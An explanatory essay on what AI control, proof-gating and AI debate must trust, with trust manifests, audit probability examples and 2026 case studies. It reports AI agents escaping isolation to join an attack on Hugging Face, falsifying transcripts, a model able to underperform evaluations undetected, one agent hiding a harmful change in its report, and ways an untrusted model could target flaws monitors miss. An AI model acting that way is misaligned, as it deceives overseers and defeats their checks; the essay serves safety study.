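# What AI control, proof-gating and AI debate must trust

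## The three schemes and what a trusted computing base is

AI control, proof-gating and AI debate are three ways to use the work of an AI system that nobody has good reason to trust. The system may be more capable than the people who use it, and its developers may be unable to rule out that it makes serious mistakes or deceives them. Each scheme lets the system do the work and checks the result before anyone relies on it. But the check itself depends on other AI models, people, software and mathematical descriptions, and if these fail, it provides little protection. Computer security has long dealt with the same problem, and its term for the parts on which a system's safety depends is the trusted computing base.

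The problem has become practical because AI systems now write much of their own developers' code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a newer figure from the company's stock-market filing, more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution and that the number comes from the company's internal records.

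### The trusted computing base

The idea comes from military computing. In 1972, James P. Anderson & Co., working for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor", a guard that checks every attempt by a program to access data and allows only those on a list of permitted accesses. The guard had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, built on these requirements. Because it also had to cover systems whose guard was too large or too complex to meet the size requirement in full, it used a broader term, "trusted computing base". The glossary defines this as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that together enforce a security policy, including hardware and firmware. The Department of Defense wanted the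 base to be as simple as its job allows, because confidence in it drops as its code grows. It also wanted designers to draw the boundary so that nobody has to trust anything outside it.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the trusted computing base as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without doing harm. Suppose a computer has to decide whether to let someone open a file. Finding evidence that the person has the right to do so may require searching databases and messaging distant servers, any of which could be faulty or hostile. But once the evidence is found, a very simple algorithm can check that it justifies opening the file. Only that algorithm, along with the relevant encryption mechanism and keys, belongs to the trusted computing base.

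This arrangement is appealing for AI because a small component that people understand checks the output of a large, clever component that nobody understands. It works for file access because the evidence settles whether to grant access and is much easier to check than to find. It is far less clear whether both conditions hold for the output of a capable AI, and the answer depends on the kind of output and the kind of check.

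Applied to AI, the trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure can break a system's safety claim, whatever the other parts do. A safety claim is a statement such as "no harmful change gets into this program". This definition is wider than the old one because it includes people. The Department of Defense counted only mechanisms, though it conceded that a base also needs administrators to enter the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. MITRE, the research corporation that had worked on forerunners of the criteria, limited its own specification to hardware and software and left personnel and physical security to other rules.

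That boundary is too narrow for a scheme in which a tired auditor can approve a harmful output. In the textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?*, Ross Anderson distinguishes six meanings of "system", from a single component up to everything including staff, managers and customers. He generally uses the widest because he considers ignoring the human components one of the largest causes of security failure. By the same reasoning, anyone whose mistake can break the safety claim belongs in the base. A trust manifest lists everything in the base, with a reason for relying on each item.

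### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Ross Anderson takes these definitions from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Under them, calling something trusted is closer to a warning than to the compliment it is in ordinary speech. His example is an NSA employee seen in an airport toilet selling secret key material to a foreign diplomat. Assuming nobody authorised the sale, the employee is trusted but not trustworthy.

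Gollmann (2006) writes in *Why Trust is Bad for Security* that "TCBs do not guarantee trust, they ask for it". In the 1980s, he writes, a trusted component was one that could hurt you, and a trustworthy component was one that came with evidence that it would not. Later projects blurred this distinction. An industry group defined its "roots of trust" as components that must always behave as expected, because nobody can detect their misbehaviour, but then spoke of the trustworthiness of the whole platform.

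Definitions of "trustworthy" also differ. Ross Anderson uses the word for a component that will not fail, while Gollmann uses it to describe the evidence. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as worthy of trust to fulfil whatever critical requirements may apply, but its definition doesn't specify how anyone would find out. Nobody can check in advance whether a component will fail, so someone reviewing a safety claim needs a more modest definition, in which a part is trustworthy if it is unlikely to fail, based on evidence that one person can state and another can examine.

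The distinction between the words also shows that a designer can improve a system in two ways. The designer can remove a part from the trusted computing base, so that its failure no longer matters, or leave it there and collect better evidence about it.

The vocabulary of AI control makes it easy to confuse "trusted" with "trustworthy". A *trusted model* is a weaker AI that developers judge unlikely to work against its overseers and use to check a more capable one. They are judging it trustworthy, but the model is also trusted in the security sense, because the scheme can fail if the model does. An *untrusted model* is a capable AI whose outputs developers treat as possibly harmful or deceptive as a precaution, though the model may in fact be well behaved.

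### The three schemes

In AI control, an untrusted model does the work, such as writing code. A trusted model estimates how suspicious each output looks, and human auditors examine the most suspicious ones. The developers accept an output if the trusted model rates it unsuspicious or an auditor clears it. Containment limits what the untrusted model can reach. For example, the model may have no internet connection and no permission to alter the finished product. The aim is to stay safe even if the untrusted model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

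In proof-gating, an AI must deliver a formal proof along with its output. A formal proof spells out every logical step so that a program can check it. People first write a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the output must satisfy. If the output acts on something outside itself, they also need a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment, and the proof holds relative to that model. The world model is one of the main components of the research framework known as guaranteed safe AI. The AI then looks for a proof that its output meets the specification. A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking such proofs, and its kernel is the small part that decides whether a proof is valid. (This differs from the "security kernel" of the Orange Book, which is the implementation of the reference monitor.) The gate opens if the kernel accepts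 the proof, regardless of who wrote it or why.

In AI debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, such as whether some output is safe. They take turns under fixed rules, and each tries to expose the other's errors. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI, reads the exchange and decides who is right. The judge is less capable than the debaters and could not have answered the question alone. The hope is that following a good argument, with an opponent attacking the bad ones, takes less ability than finding the answer. People then act on the answer the judge picks.

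### False acceptance and false rejection

All three schemes end by accepting or rejecting an output. Each can err by accepting an output that is unsafe or wrong (a false acceptance) or by rejecting one that is safe and correct (a false rejection).

Only false acceptance threatens safety. When an output is rejected, nothing changes and the existing program keeps running. False rejection makes the scheme less useful, because somebody loses the work or has to do it again. If the rejected change would have repaired a dangerous fault, the fault stays, which can be serious, but the scheme did not add the fault and its claim to keep harmful changes out still holds. Lampson and colleagues had the same asymmetry in mind when they asked for systems to be "fail-secure", meaning that if an untrusted component breaks, the system may wrongly deny access but will not wrongly grant it. The corresponding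 aim for an untrusted AI is that it can do nothing worse than waste people's time.

A scheme that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, but it is useless, so a figure for safety means little without a figure for usefulness. The denominator also matters. Suppose an untrusted model submits 1,000 changes to a program, 10 of them harmful, and the auditors have time to read 50. A trusted model picks out the 50 most suspicious, which include 8 of the harmful changes. The auditors reject all 8, but they also reject 6 of the 42 harmless changes they read. The scheme has then made 6 false rejections and 2 false acceptances. Those 2 are 20% of the harmful changes, which is the false acceptance rate, but only 0.2% of all the changes. Both percentages are correct, but only the first helps predict what would happen if the model began to submit harmful changes more often.

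Real checkers can miss many flaws. Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer to read proposed changes to its code. The company later estimated that, if the reviewer had read every earlier change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The rest would have been false acceptances. This was a hard sample because every bug in it had already reached the public, so the figure does not measure the reviewer's miss rate on ordinary bugs. But these were presumably honest mistakes, and a flaw that a capable model hides on purpose could be harder to spot.

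### An example: the archive program

An archive, such as a zip file, packs many files into one and stores a name and contents for each. An unpacking program reads the names and writes the files into a folder the user has chosen. But a name can include "../", which many computers read as "go up one folder". A careless program will follow this out of the chosen folder and may overwrite a file that the computer runs when it starts. Whoever made the archive can then take over the machine. The safety claim for the unpacking program is therefore that it never writes a file outside the chosen folder when it unpacks an archive.

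Now an untrusted model submits a change that makes the program faster by rewriting the routine that turns each stored name into a location on the disk. The change may be exactly the improvement it appears to be, or it may also contain a flaw, planted or accidental, that lets certain unusual names point to locations outside the folder. The program's existing tests do not try such names, so they pass in either case and cannot settle whether to accept the change.

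Under AI control, the untrusted model writes the change in a sandbox, a computing environment from which it cannot touch the real program. The trusted model compares the new code with the old and gives the change a suspicion score. If the score is high, an auditor reads the code and decides whether to accept it. If the score is low, the change goes into the program, and a person might never look at it. This scheme depends on the trusted model or the auditor noticing the flaw, and on the sandbox containing the untrusted model until they have finished.

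Under proof-gating, nobody needs to read the new code at all. The specification says that for every archive *a* and every folder *d*, each location to which the program writes when it unpacks *a* into *d* lies inside *d*:

∀*a* ∀*d* ∀*p* ( *p* ∈ writes(*a*, *d*) → *p* is inside *d* )

The set writes(*a*, *d*) depends on how the computer turns names into locations, so the world model has to describe how it does this. The untrusted model submits its change with a proof of this statement, and the kernel checks the proof. If the change is harmless but the untrusted model cannot find a proof, the result is a false rejection. Trusting an accepted change means trusting that the kernel is correct, that the specification captures what users want, and that the world model matches real computers.

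Under debate, two AIs argue over whether the change can make the program write outside the chosen folder. One argues that it can, naming a specific archive entry and tracing it through the code, line by line, to a location outside the folder. The other argues that the change is safe, and has to say which step in that trace is wrong. The judge can then examine only the disputed step. If the judge sides with the second AI, the change goes in. That decision depends on the judge getting the disputed step right, and on rules that make a real flaw easier to expose than to explain away.

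## How to list what a scheme trusts

The safety claim for the archive program was that it never writes a file outside the chosen folder. No scheme can establish this outright, because every check relies on assumptions. A scheme can only support the conditional claim that an output is safe if the scheme accepts it and assumptions A₁ to Aₙ all hold. Listing what the scheme trusts means finding those assumptions.

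### The conditional claim

Under proof-gating, the claim for the archive program might read as follows. If the kernel accepts the proof, the new code never writes outside the chosen folder, provided that:

- A₁: the kernel accepts only valid proofs;
- A₂: the formal specification rules out everything that users would call writing outside the folder;
- A₃: the world model correctly describes how a computer turns names into locations;
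- A₄: the program on users' machines behaves like the code in the proof.

A₄ is easy to miss until someone writes out the whole sentence and checks whether the conclusion follows. The proof covers the source code, but users run the compiler's output.

An assumption should be specific enough that a test could refute it. For example, a scheme should assume that "the auditor rejects any change that lets a stored name point outside the folder" rather than that "the auditor is competent", which is hard to refute. An assumption should also not be so broad that it restates the safety claim, as "the trusted model catches every harmful change" does. The scheme's safety would then follow from the assumption only because the two say the same thing.

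*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a good example of such a claim for a system that checks the work of AI agents. The claim is that if the system reports a property as certified, the property holds for the input as a trusted parser reads it, relative to a fixed specification, assuming only what the trust manifest lists. A parser is code that turns raw text into a structure a program can use. A verdict of "not certified" does not show whether the property holds.

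### Which parts belong on the list

The next step is to ask, for each part of the scheme, whether its failure alone could cause a false acceptance. If so, that part goes on the list. The kernel clearly belongs there, but the untrusted model's search for a proof does not, because a bad proof only leads to a rejection.

It helps to also list the parts that a scheme does not need to trust. A reviewer who sees only the trusted parts cannot tell whether somebody ruled out a missing part or overlooked it. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a computer-assisted result about the smallest networks that can sort 11 or 12 values, has a table that marks each component as inside or outside the trusted base and gives a reason. The hardware, the operating system and the proof assistant's checking are inside. The program that checks the final certificate is outside,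 because a machine-checked proof covers it. *Certified Control* (2021), on the safety of autonomous vehicles, adds that placing a part outside the base needs its own justification. The designers must also show that the parts outside cannot interfere with the parts inside.

If a scheme uses a second checker as a backup and both must accept an output, neither can cause a false acceptance alone. Applying the test to each checker separately would therefore drop both from the list, even though the scheme depends on them. The list should instead include the pair as a single item, with the assumption that at least one of the two rejects any bad output.

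A part can also come off the list when a proof makes trusting it unnecessary, as with the processor design in *Granite* (2026), a method for verifying hardware. Granite's list still includes a description, about 700 lines long, of what the processor should do and what it may leak, models of the memory and the external world, the proof assistant's kernel, and the program that prints the finished circuit in a hardware language.

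### Parts that are easy to forget

A printing error in that last program would put a different circuit into the hardware from the one in the proof, even though the program looks like a formality. One way to find such parts is to follow an output from when the untrusted AI writes it to when it takes effect, and note every program or person that reads, copies, translates or approves it.

**Parsers and support code.** *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a weekend test of lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. A Claude agent fuzzed the program, feeding it automatically varied inputs. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a bug in the part that reads archive files, which no proof covered, and another in Lean's runtime, the support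 code beneath every Lean program. *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) had reported a similar pattern. Of 16 bugs, by far the largest group lay where verified code met unverified code, in interface layers of only a few hundred lines, and two were in the specifications.

**Build tools.** Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an earlier paper on AI-written security software, includes the compiler in its trust base because the proofs concern source code and the compiler itself has no proof. Even a compiler with a proof requires some trust. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) identifies places where errors could still produce wrong code, including the models of the source and target languages and the way the compiler calls outside algorithms.

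If an auditor decides by reading a log of what the untrusted model did, the program that writes the log and anything that can edit the log belong on the list. They don't belong on it if the log only helps to find evidence that a checker then examines from scratch.

The list of what a scheme trusts includes whoever approves the specification and anyone who can change the gate's settings. It also includes tests if acceptance depends on them. *The Prover Is the Judge* warns against relying on tests by the agent that wrote the code, because if the agent has misunderstood the task, its tests may contain the same mistake and the code will pass them.

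### How the doubts add up

Once the list exists, elementary probability gives a limit on the risk. If the conditional claim is valid, a false acceptance can happen only when at least one assumption fails, so

P(false acceptance) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + P(A₂ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails).

If a scheme relies on ten assumptions that each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance of false acceptance is at most 10%. This follows from a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The bound holds however the failures are related. It can also be reached if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, so justifying a lower figure requires knowing more about how the failures are related.

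The sum grows quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to a fragment of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The fragment had only seven components, yet 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that developers could reach this for judgements about an uncertain future. Multiplying the seven confidences gives almost the same answer, but that method assumes independent failures. (Barrett and colleagues describe the sum as exact for independent failures. It is exact when no two failures can happen together.)

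The sum also covers only the parts that someone has listed. A forgotten part adds to the real risk but not to the total, so a long list with a high total may just mean that the reviewer was more careful.

### Five questions for each item

Precise probabilities are rarely available for a human auditor or a world model. It is usually more informative to ask the same five questions about every item:

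1. Can the untrusted AI choose what reaches it?
2. Does its failure show?
3. Can someone test it against known answers?
4. Is there an independent second check?
5. How fast can someone repair it?

**Choice of input.** In a computation that people run once, such as the sorting-network proof, only bugs that this particular run triggers can do harm. A rare bug then hardly matters. It matters much more if an untrusted AI can keep trying. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1 random attempt in 10,000 hits a flaw. The chance of hitting it at least once in 10,000 attempts is

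1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%,

and in 30,000 attempts it is about 95%. Attempts on software can be very cheap: the lean-zip test took about 19 hours for its 105 million runs. An AI that can read the checker's code may need far fewer, because it does not have to guess at random. It matters, then, how many attempts the AI gets and whether it can practise out of sight. It might practise on its own copy of a public proof checker, for example, but it has no copy of a particular human auditor.

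**Visibility.** A security analyst can ask a solver (a program that searches for a way to meet a set of constraints) whether an attack exists. If the solver answers "yes", it also produces an attack that anyone can examine. A wrong "no" can go unnoticed indefinitely because it comes with nothing to examine. Philipp gives an example of a silent failure in a validator, a component that has to confirm that a translation has kept its meaning. Four of six independent reviews found faults in the description of meaning behind the validator, which had reported full success every time.

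**Known answers.** A tester can give a component cases with a known verdict, especially cases it must reject. The tester can also plant small errors in the component itself and check whether the existing tests fail. Philipp did this with a parser, and the tests that the AI agents had written missed 15 of 18 planted errors. Three of those 15 could make the system accept a false claim. After the agents added 101 tests, the tests caught all 18 errors. Some items have no known answers to test against. For example, nobody has a complete list of the facts that a world model should contain.

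The benefit of adding a second checker depends almost entirely on how much its misses overlap with the first's. Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of bad outputs, and a bad output gets through only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, 0.01% of bad outputs get through. If half of each checker's misses are shared, about 0.5% get through, which is fifty times as many. If all are shared, 1% get through, the same as with one checker.

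AI models' errors seem to overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was greater between more accurate models. After adjusting for accuracy, it was only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, so choosing a second model from a different company may help less than one would hope.

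More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reported that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, whereas 15 independent models that were each right only half the time would all be wrong on about 0.003%. The overlap could be larger or smaller for hidden flaws in code than for exam questions, so anyone who claims that two AI checkers are independent should have to measure how often they fail together on the kind of failure that matters.

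**Repair.** Fixing a flaw stops only future false acceptances, so somebody still has to recheck what the scheme accepted earlier. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a favourable case. The security company found a mismatch in Lean, outside the kernel, that let a bogus proof pass if it relied on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and corrected the rest within five days, but the problem had affected every stable version up to that point. Rechecking is easy if the proofs are on file, and much harder if the acceptances came from an auditor's judgement.

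### A finished list

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026) probably contains the most useful model of a trust manifest for AI-generated work. Philipp, at the German company secunet, set up a system in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write every program and proof. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but reads none of the generated code or proofs.

The system mainly checks answers from solvers. A solver has to deliver a certificate, a step-by-step record of its reasoning, and its answer counts only if a verified checker accepts the certificate. A verified checker is one with a machine-checked proof that it accepts no false claim. Most certificate formats have two such checkers. One comes from the proof assistant Isabelle, and the agents wrote the other in the programming language Rust and verified it with a tool called Verus. Verus itself relies on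 a solver, so Philipp also used the checkers to certify the solver's answers behind Verus's verdicts. The checkers certified all 3,726 answers for 20 software packages, which included the Rust checkers. The packages were Philipp's own, so this does not show how much of other people's code the method would cover.

The agents, their tests and their reports are therefore all untrusted, as are the certificates and the solvers, several of which turned out to have defects. The manifest lists what remains. Philipp gives the size of the trusted code in non-blank lines:

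| Trusted item | Lines | What its failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 | Make a correct proof establish the wrong thing |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 | Tie the Rust checker's proof to a different statement |
| Parsers and driver programs for the Isabelle checkers | 5,649 | Misread the question, so that the certificate answers another one |
| Parser for one of the Rust checkers | 1,659 | The same |
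| Input and output code of the Rust checkers | 1,150 | Print "verified" after a rejection |
| Tools that enforce the process | 1,357 | Let an agent change a specification or hide an unproved assumption |

These add up to about 14,900 lines. The agents wrote roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and verified Rust. A person reviews only the specifications and their copies, about 5,100 lines. No person has read the trusted parsers. Philipp considers this acceptable because each one has either a second implementation or systematic tests with planted errors, and because the manifest lists the parsers.

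The line count understates the trusted base because it leaves out Isabelle's kernel, the compilers and the front end of Verus. The manifest lists all of these, and some are large. Philipp also excludes attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the build machine. That is a legitimate choice of scope, but someone who adopts the list would have to add these items back, as the sorting-network table does with the hardware and the operating system.

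Each entry in a manifest includes a justification. A tool compares the unproved assumptions in the code with those in the manifest and raises an error if they differ, so the list cannot fall out of date unnoticed. Nobody outside the agents' environment signs the manifests yet.

Philipp also separates a specification's integrity, meaning that the text stays as the reviewers approved it, from its correctness. After review, the system freezes the specification and refuses changes from the agents that work to satisfy it. This protects integrity but not correctness, because a frozen specification can still be wrong. One of Philipp's own specifications requires only that a checker never accept a false claim, so a checker that secretly copied its input to an outsider would still satisfy it. The two properties need separate entries on a list, since software can enforce integrity but correctness depends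 on people noticing what a text leaves out.

### Testing the list with seeded defects

A manifest is a set of claims, and Philipp tested them by planting defects, each meant to get a passing verdict for something false. The verified checkers rejected all 5 false certificates, and the translation validator stopped all 39 attacks on it. But 14 of the 17 defects aimed at the tools that enforce the process got through. Philipp traced these failures to six gaps, three where a safeguard was incomplete and three where there was none. After repairs, the same defects no longer passed.

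The result fits the five questions well. An untrusted agent could choose the inputs to both the checkers and the process tools. But the checkers had proofs, a second implementation in most cases, and thousands of test cases that they had to reject. The process tools were ordinary code written by the same agents, with much less hostile testing, and a leak in them looked exactly like success.

The test is limited by its catalogue of defects. An AI agent wrote the catalogue, so it covers only attacks that this agent could name, and the final figures come from the same catalogue that guided the repairs. Philipp first tried AI attackers that would devise their own attacks, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. One had already made a harmful change, but wrote in its final report that it had created nothing.

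One remaining weakness is that nearly all the agents, including the reviewers, use the same model, and Philipp concedes that working in separate sessions does not make their errors independent. This matters less for proofs, because different kernels and solvers check them, but it matters for specifications, parsers and reviews. Another weakness is that the process tools run under the same user account as the agents. The tools stopped every attack in the catalogue after the repairs, but an agent that set out to disable them might still succeed. The remedy is to enforce the rules from somewhere the agents cannot reach, which Philipp leaves to future work.

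## What AI control trusts: weaker models, human auditors and containment

Most items on Philipp's list were programs, which a tester can run millions of times. AI control depends much more on the judgement of a weaker model and of people, so its list has fewer items that anyone can test that thoroughly.

Nobody expects the trusted model or the auditors to catch everything, so the safety claim has to be about probabilities. For the archive program, it might be that a harmful change has at most a stated chance of getting into the program, provided that:

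- B₁: the trusted model does not deliberately give harmful changes a low suspicion score;
- B₂: the trusted model passes a harmful change to the auditors at least a stated share of the time;
- B₃: an auditor who reads a harmful change rejects it at least a stated share of the time;
- B₄: the untrusted model cannot alter the real program, or anything that checks its work, and the logs show what it did.

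B₁ and B₂ need different evidence, even though a trusted model that hid harmful changes would violate both. A model could find every flaw that testers plant and still not report a real one.

Two more assumptions concern the evidence. The first is that the evaluation that sorted models into trusted and untrusted was right, since that evaluation is the main reason to believe B₁. The second is that the tests behind the stated shares were as hard as the real untrusted model would make them. B₁ to B₄ might still hold by luck if either assumption is wrong, so these two add no terms to the sum of failure probabilities, but they belong in the trust manifest because they are the reasons to believe the other items.

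| What the scheme relies on | Can the untrusted AI choose what reaches it? | Does its failure show? | Can someone test it against known answers? | Is there an independent second check? | How fast is repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trusted model is harmless | Yes | Rarely, because a deliberate low score looks like an honest miss | Only for its behaviour in tests | Auditors reading a random sample | Quick to replace the model, slow to recheck what it passed |
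| The trusted model notices flaws | Yes | No | Yes, with planted flaws | Auditors reading a random sample | Quick to replace the model, slow to recheck what it passed |
| The sorting of models was right | Yes, if a model can recognise a test | Usually only after an incident | Partly, with models trained to misbehave | Outside evaluators | Slow |
| Auditors have time and skill | Yes | No | Yes, with planted flaws | A second auditor | Slow, because people need training |
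| Containment and logs work | Yes, by probing them | Sometimes, if the logs are intact | Yes, with staged break-ins | Monitoring from outside the sandbox | Often quick for a wrong setting |
| The tests were hard enough | Yes, by holding back during them | Usually only after an incident | No | Outside testers | Slow, because someone has to measure every figure again |

### What an audit catches

Suppose, as an illustration, that an untrusted model produces 10,000 outputs a day. Auditors read 100 of them, chosen at random, and recognise a bad output 80% of the time when they read one. The chance that they catch one particular bad output is

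100/10,000 × 0.8 = 0.8%.

If the model produces 100 bad outputs, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 55%.

On average, about 99 of the 100 still get through. The 55% therefore helps only if one catch makes the developers stop the model and recheck its earlier work. Random reading can work against harm that requires many bad outputs, but it does almost nothing against harm that requires only one, such as a flaw in the archive program.

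If a trusted model chooses the 100 outputs instead and includes a given bad one 60% of the time, the chance of catching it rises to 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, sixty times as high. But this gain depends entirely on the trusted model. If the model never picks outputs with a certain type of flaw, the auditors never see that flaw, and a random sample would have given them a better chance of catching it.

The 60% is also an average. The trusted model might pick flaws of half the types every time and flaws of the other types only 20% of the time. An untrusted model that knew this would use only the other types, and the chance of catching a flaw would fall from 48% to 16%. A rate measured on typical flaws is therefore weak evidence of how often flaws selected by a capable model would be caught.

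Auditors can protect themselves somewhat by reading a random sample of what the trusted model passed. If they reserve 20 of their 100 places for this, any bad output has about a 0.16% chance of being caught, however badly the trusted model performs. The sample stops very few bad outputs, but it provides evidence of how often the trusted model passes them. If 1 in 100 of the passed outputs were bad, the auditors would find one about every six days.

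OpenAI does something similar when it monitors its own AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system, which the company published on 29 October 2026. Simple classifiers scan a model's internal activity, and a random 5% of what they pass goes to further review, starting with an AI reviewer. If the classifiers missed 14 problems in a row, there would be a 49% chance that none of them reached this review, so even a perfect review could miss them all. Training runs of the most advanced models skip the classifiers and go straight to the AI reviewer, so the random sample doesn't measure what that reviewer misses.

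Auditors also need time to recognise 80% of the flaws in the outputs they read. At half an hour per output, reading 100 outputs a day takes 50 working hours, and reading all 10,000 would take 5,000. If developers tell the same auditors to read twice as many outputs, the auditors will probably recognise a smaller share of the flaws in them. A developer can measure this by planting flawed outputs among the ordinary ones, without telling the auditors which they are, and repeating the test at different workloads.

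### Whether models make the same mistakes

The trusted model's misses do more damage when they overlap with the untrusted model's mistakes. For example, if both models are wrong about how a computer reads file names, the trusted model will not flag the untrusted model's code as suspicious.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what such overlap does when AI models judge each other. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because accurate models agree often by chance. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and err independently, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions. The researchers therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

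κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. This version of κ also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

Nine models marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Some of this could reflect the answering models' accuracy, but after adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

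Goel and colleagues separately compared 130 models, grouping them by accuracy and measuring how similar each was to models from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models, and question difficulty explained little of this. But the similarity scores came from multiple-choice questions, which may themselves cause part of the overlap. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and accurate models may prefer those.

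Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and estimated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for *n* judges with average error correlation ρ gives the same figure:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

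As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared mistakes before relying on a vote.

A different kind of AI judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, at scoring work against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. But the comparison covered only two decision models, and it could not show whether the shared errors came from shared training or from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters. Where the raters disagreed, some of the "errors" may have been defensible scores.

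Choosing a trusted model is hard. A more capable model should notice more flaws, but its mistakes are more likely to overlap with those of other capable models, and developers have less reason to think it is too weak to deceive them. Developers face the same difficulty when they use weaker models as debate judges. For AI control, the most useful measurement would be how often the trusted model and the human auditors miss the same planted flaws.

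### Sorting models into trusted and untrusted

These studies deal with honest mistakes. Developers have to judge separately, mainly from a model's behavior in evaluations, whether it would deliberately help an untrusted model.

Evaluations can miss behaviour that appears only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole task histories before it restored limited access.

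A model might also perform badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted, but a model that did could look weak enough to be used as a trusted model.

Developers should classify a model as untrusted when they are in doubt. If the model is in fact harmless, they waste some auditing. Trusting a harmful model is much worse, because the scheme then loses the check that raised the chance of a catch from 0.8% to 48% in the audit example.

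### Containment and logs in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI.

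The isolation failed at a shared service that supplied software to the agents. As METR understands it, the service's makers had not explicitly designed it to keep users apart. A trust list that contained only the sandboxes would have missed the service, as would a proof about the containment boundary whose world model left it out. Tracing everything the agents could reach, as one traces an output from writing to acceptance, would have put the service on the list.

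The logs were not fully reliable either. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although every falsification it saw was small. A small fraction of the relevant activity was also missing from the data.

METR's investigation shows how hard auditing is at this scale. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable", so even independent experts relied partly on AI models. They also relied on OpenAI for the data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage future invitations affected some decisions during editing. A manifest that lists an outside auditor should record such dependencies.

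Monitoring also had gaps. OpenAI had concentrated it on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the highest risk, but the July attack came from an evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August the company had extended monitoring to more activity that involves tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation is false. This is the right default because the activity pauses when staff are in doubt. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

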